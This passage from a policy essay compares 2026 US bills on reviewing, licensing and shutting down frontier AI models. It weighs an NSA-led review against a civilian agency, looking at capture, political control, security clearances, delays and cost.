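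| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department and NSA | Review models before release, with NSA recommendations that developers would generally have to follow |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Approve advanced models before release and disable dangerous ones |

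The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a civilian regulator. Its emergency power would also cover models that a company uses only internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A new under secretary for AI security would write rules, receive incident reports and license private firms to check developers' safety plans, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the July text sets up this office in a single line among the definitions. An earlier draft, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, would have written CAISI itself into law.

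*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was revising the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The two disagreed partly about state laws, and Trahan's new version would override only the weaker ones.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would put into statute much of what the NSA won in spring. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the regulations, but developers would submit their models to the NSA for 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. They could release a model anyway if the government missed its deadline. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, sponsored the bill, so giving a security agency this role has some support in both parties.

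Representative Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before January. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the act would probably not have covered it.

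The proposed ban on superintelligence goes furthest. It would create a cabinet department, require government approval for advanced models, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In the Senate, negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

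Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But he opposed a separate AI committee, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders also opposed one because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. Each committee oversees particular departments, so the choice of agency also affects which legislators will supervise AI.

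### Capture and political control

A civilian agency would depend on AI companies for access to models and probably for some of its staff. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards, and called for mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

Rasser argues that the June shutdown was a case of capture, because one company's private complaint led officials to ban another company's product. He thinks any agency with written findings would be less at risk of capture. That claim is too strong, because the June order lasted 18 days, whereas a captured agency could approve weak safeguards for years and make them look officially tested. His proposed protections are more convincing. He would fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, restrict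 staff moves between it and companies, and accredit several competing evaluators. The agency should also choose which evaluator checks each model. If developers chose, evaluators might compete to be lenient, as credit-rating firms did before 2008.

Critics on both sides also fear that whichever administration is in power will use the agency for political ends. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that the Biden administration imposed diversity programmes on similar bodies and warns that a future administration may try to do so again. Rasser reports that many people in AI safety already consider CAISI too politicised. To address both concerns, he proposes a statute that gives the agency's leaders fixed terms.

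Fixed terms may not be enough to protect the agency, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. Published findings might protect it better, because a president who replaced the agency's head would still have to explain to a judge why the new order contradicted the agency's own tests.

### Clearances

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about most private firms, but his argument supports having a cleared government team, which need not belong to the NSA. Rasser proposes borrowing staff from the NSA and the national laboratories and giving the civilian agency its own secure computers. Labrador's proposed reserve would include people who already have clearances.

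These replies hold only if the agency prepares in advance. An agency that starts looking for cleared staff on the day of an emergency will need the NSA to do the work. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get the necessary clearances, so the agency would also need unclassified work for them.

### Delay, and the comparison with the FDA

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared a possible review of AI models to the FDA's approval of drugs. Developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins object that such licensing could slow American companies in their competition with China, especially if officials applied unclear standards. They add that rules about release don't address dangers from models that companies use internally, such as the July attack.

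Rasser's design is milder than the FDA's because the government would have to justify any lasting restriction. He expects the 30-day review to overlap with the companies' own safety testing, so it would add less than a month. He also thinks companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown, and that foreign customers might value an American security certificate.

The agency's ability to keep up would depend on how often it had to review models. If six developers each released four covered models a year, it would have about two 30-day reviews under way at a time. If each developer released a substantially changed version every month, it would have about six. Rasser cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, more than eight times what Congress gave it for 2026. On its current budget, the agency would probably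 cause the delays that critics predict.

### A stronger agency for the security services to use

The changes that would make a civilian agency effective would also make it more useful to the NSA. The agency would have cleared staff, secure computers and early access to every frontier model. Employees on loan from the NSA would know their careers depended on going back there. The agency could keep its civilian leadership while spending more and more of its time on intelligence work.

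Leicht and Phillips-Robins partly answer this objection by arguing that if the agency were kept weak, the security services would do the work themselves. But the public would then at least know who was doing it. Rasser would require unclassified findings, audits by GAO and an expiry date, so that Congress had to decide whether to renew the agency. These measures would help outsiders notice if the agency's purpose changed, though a hostile Congress could also close the agency by letting it expire.

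They would not settle who hears first about the software flaws that the agency's tests find: the companies that could fix them or the NSA, which might want to exploit them. Rasser does not address this question.
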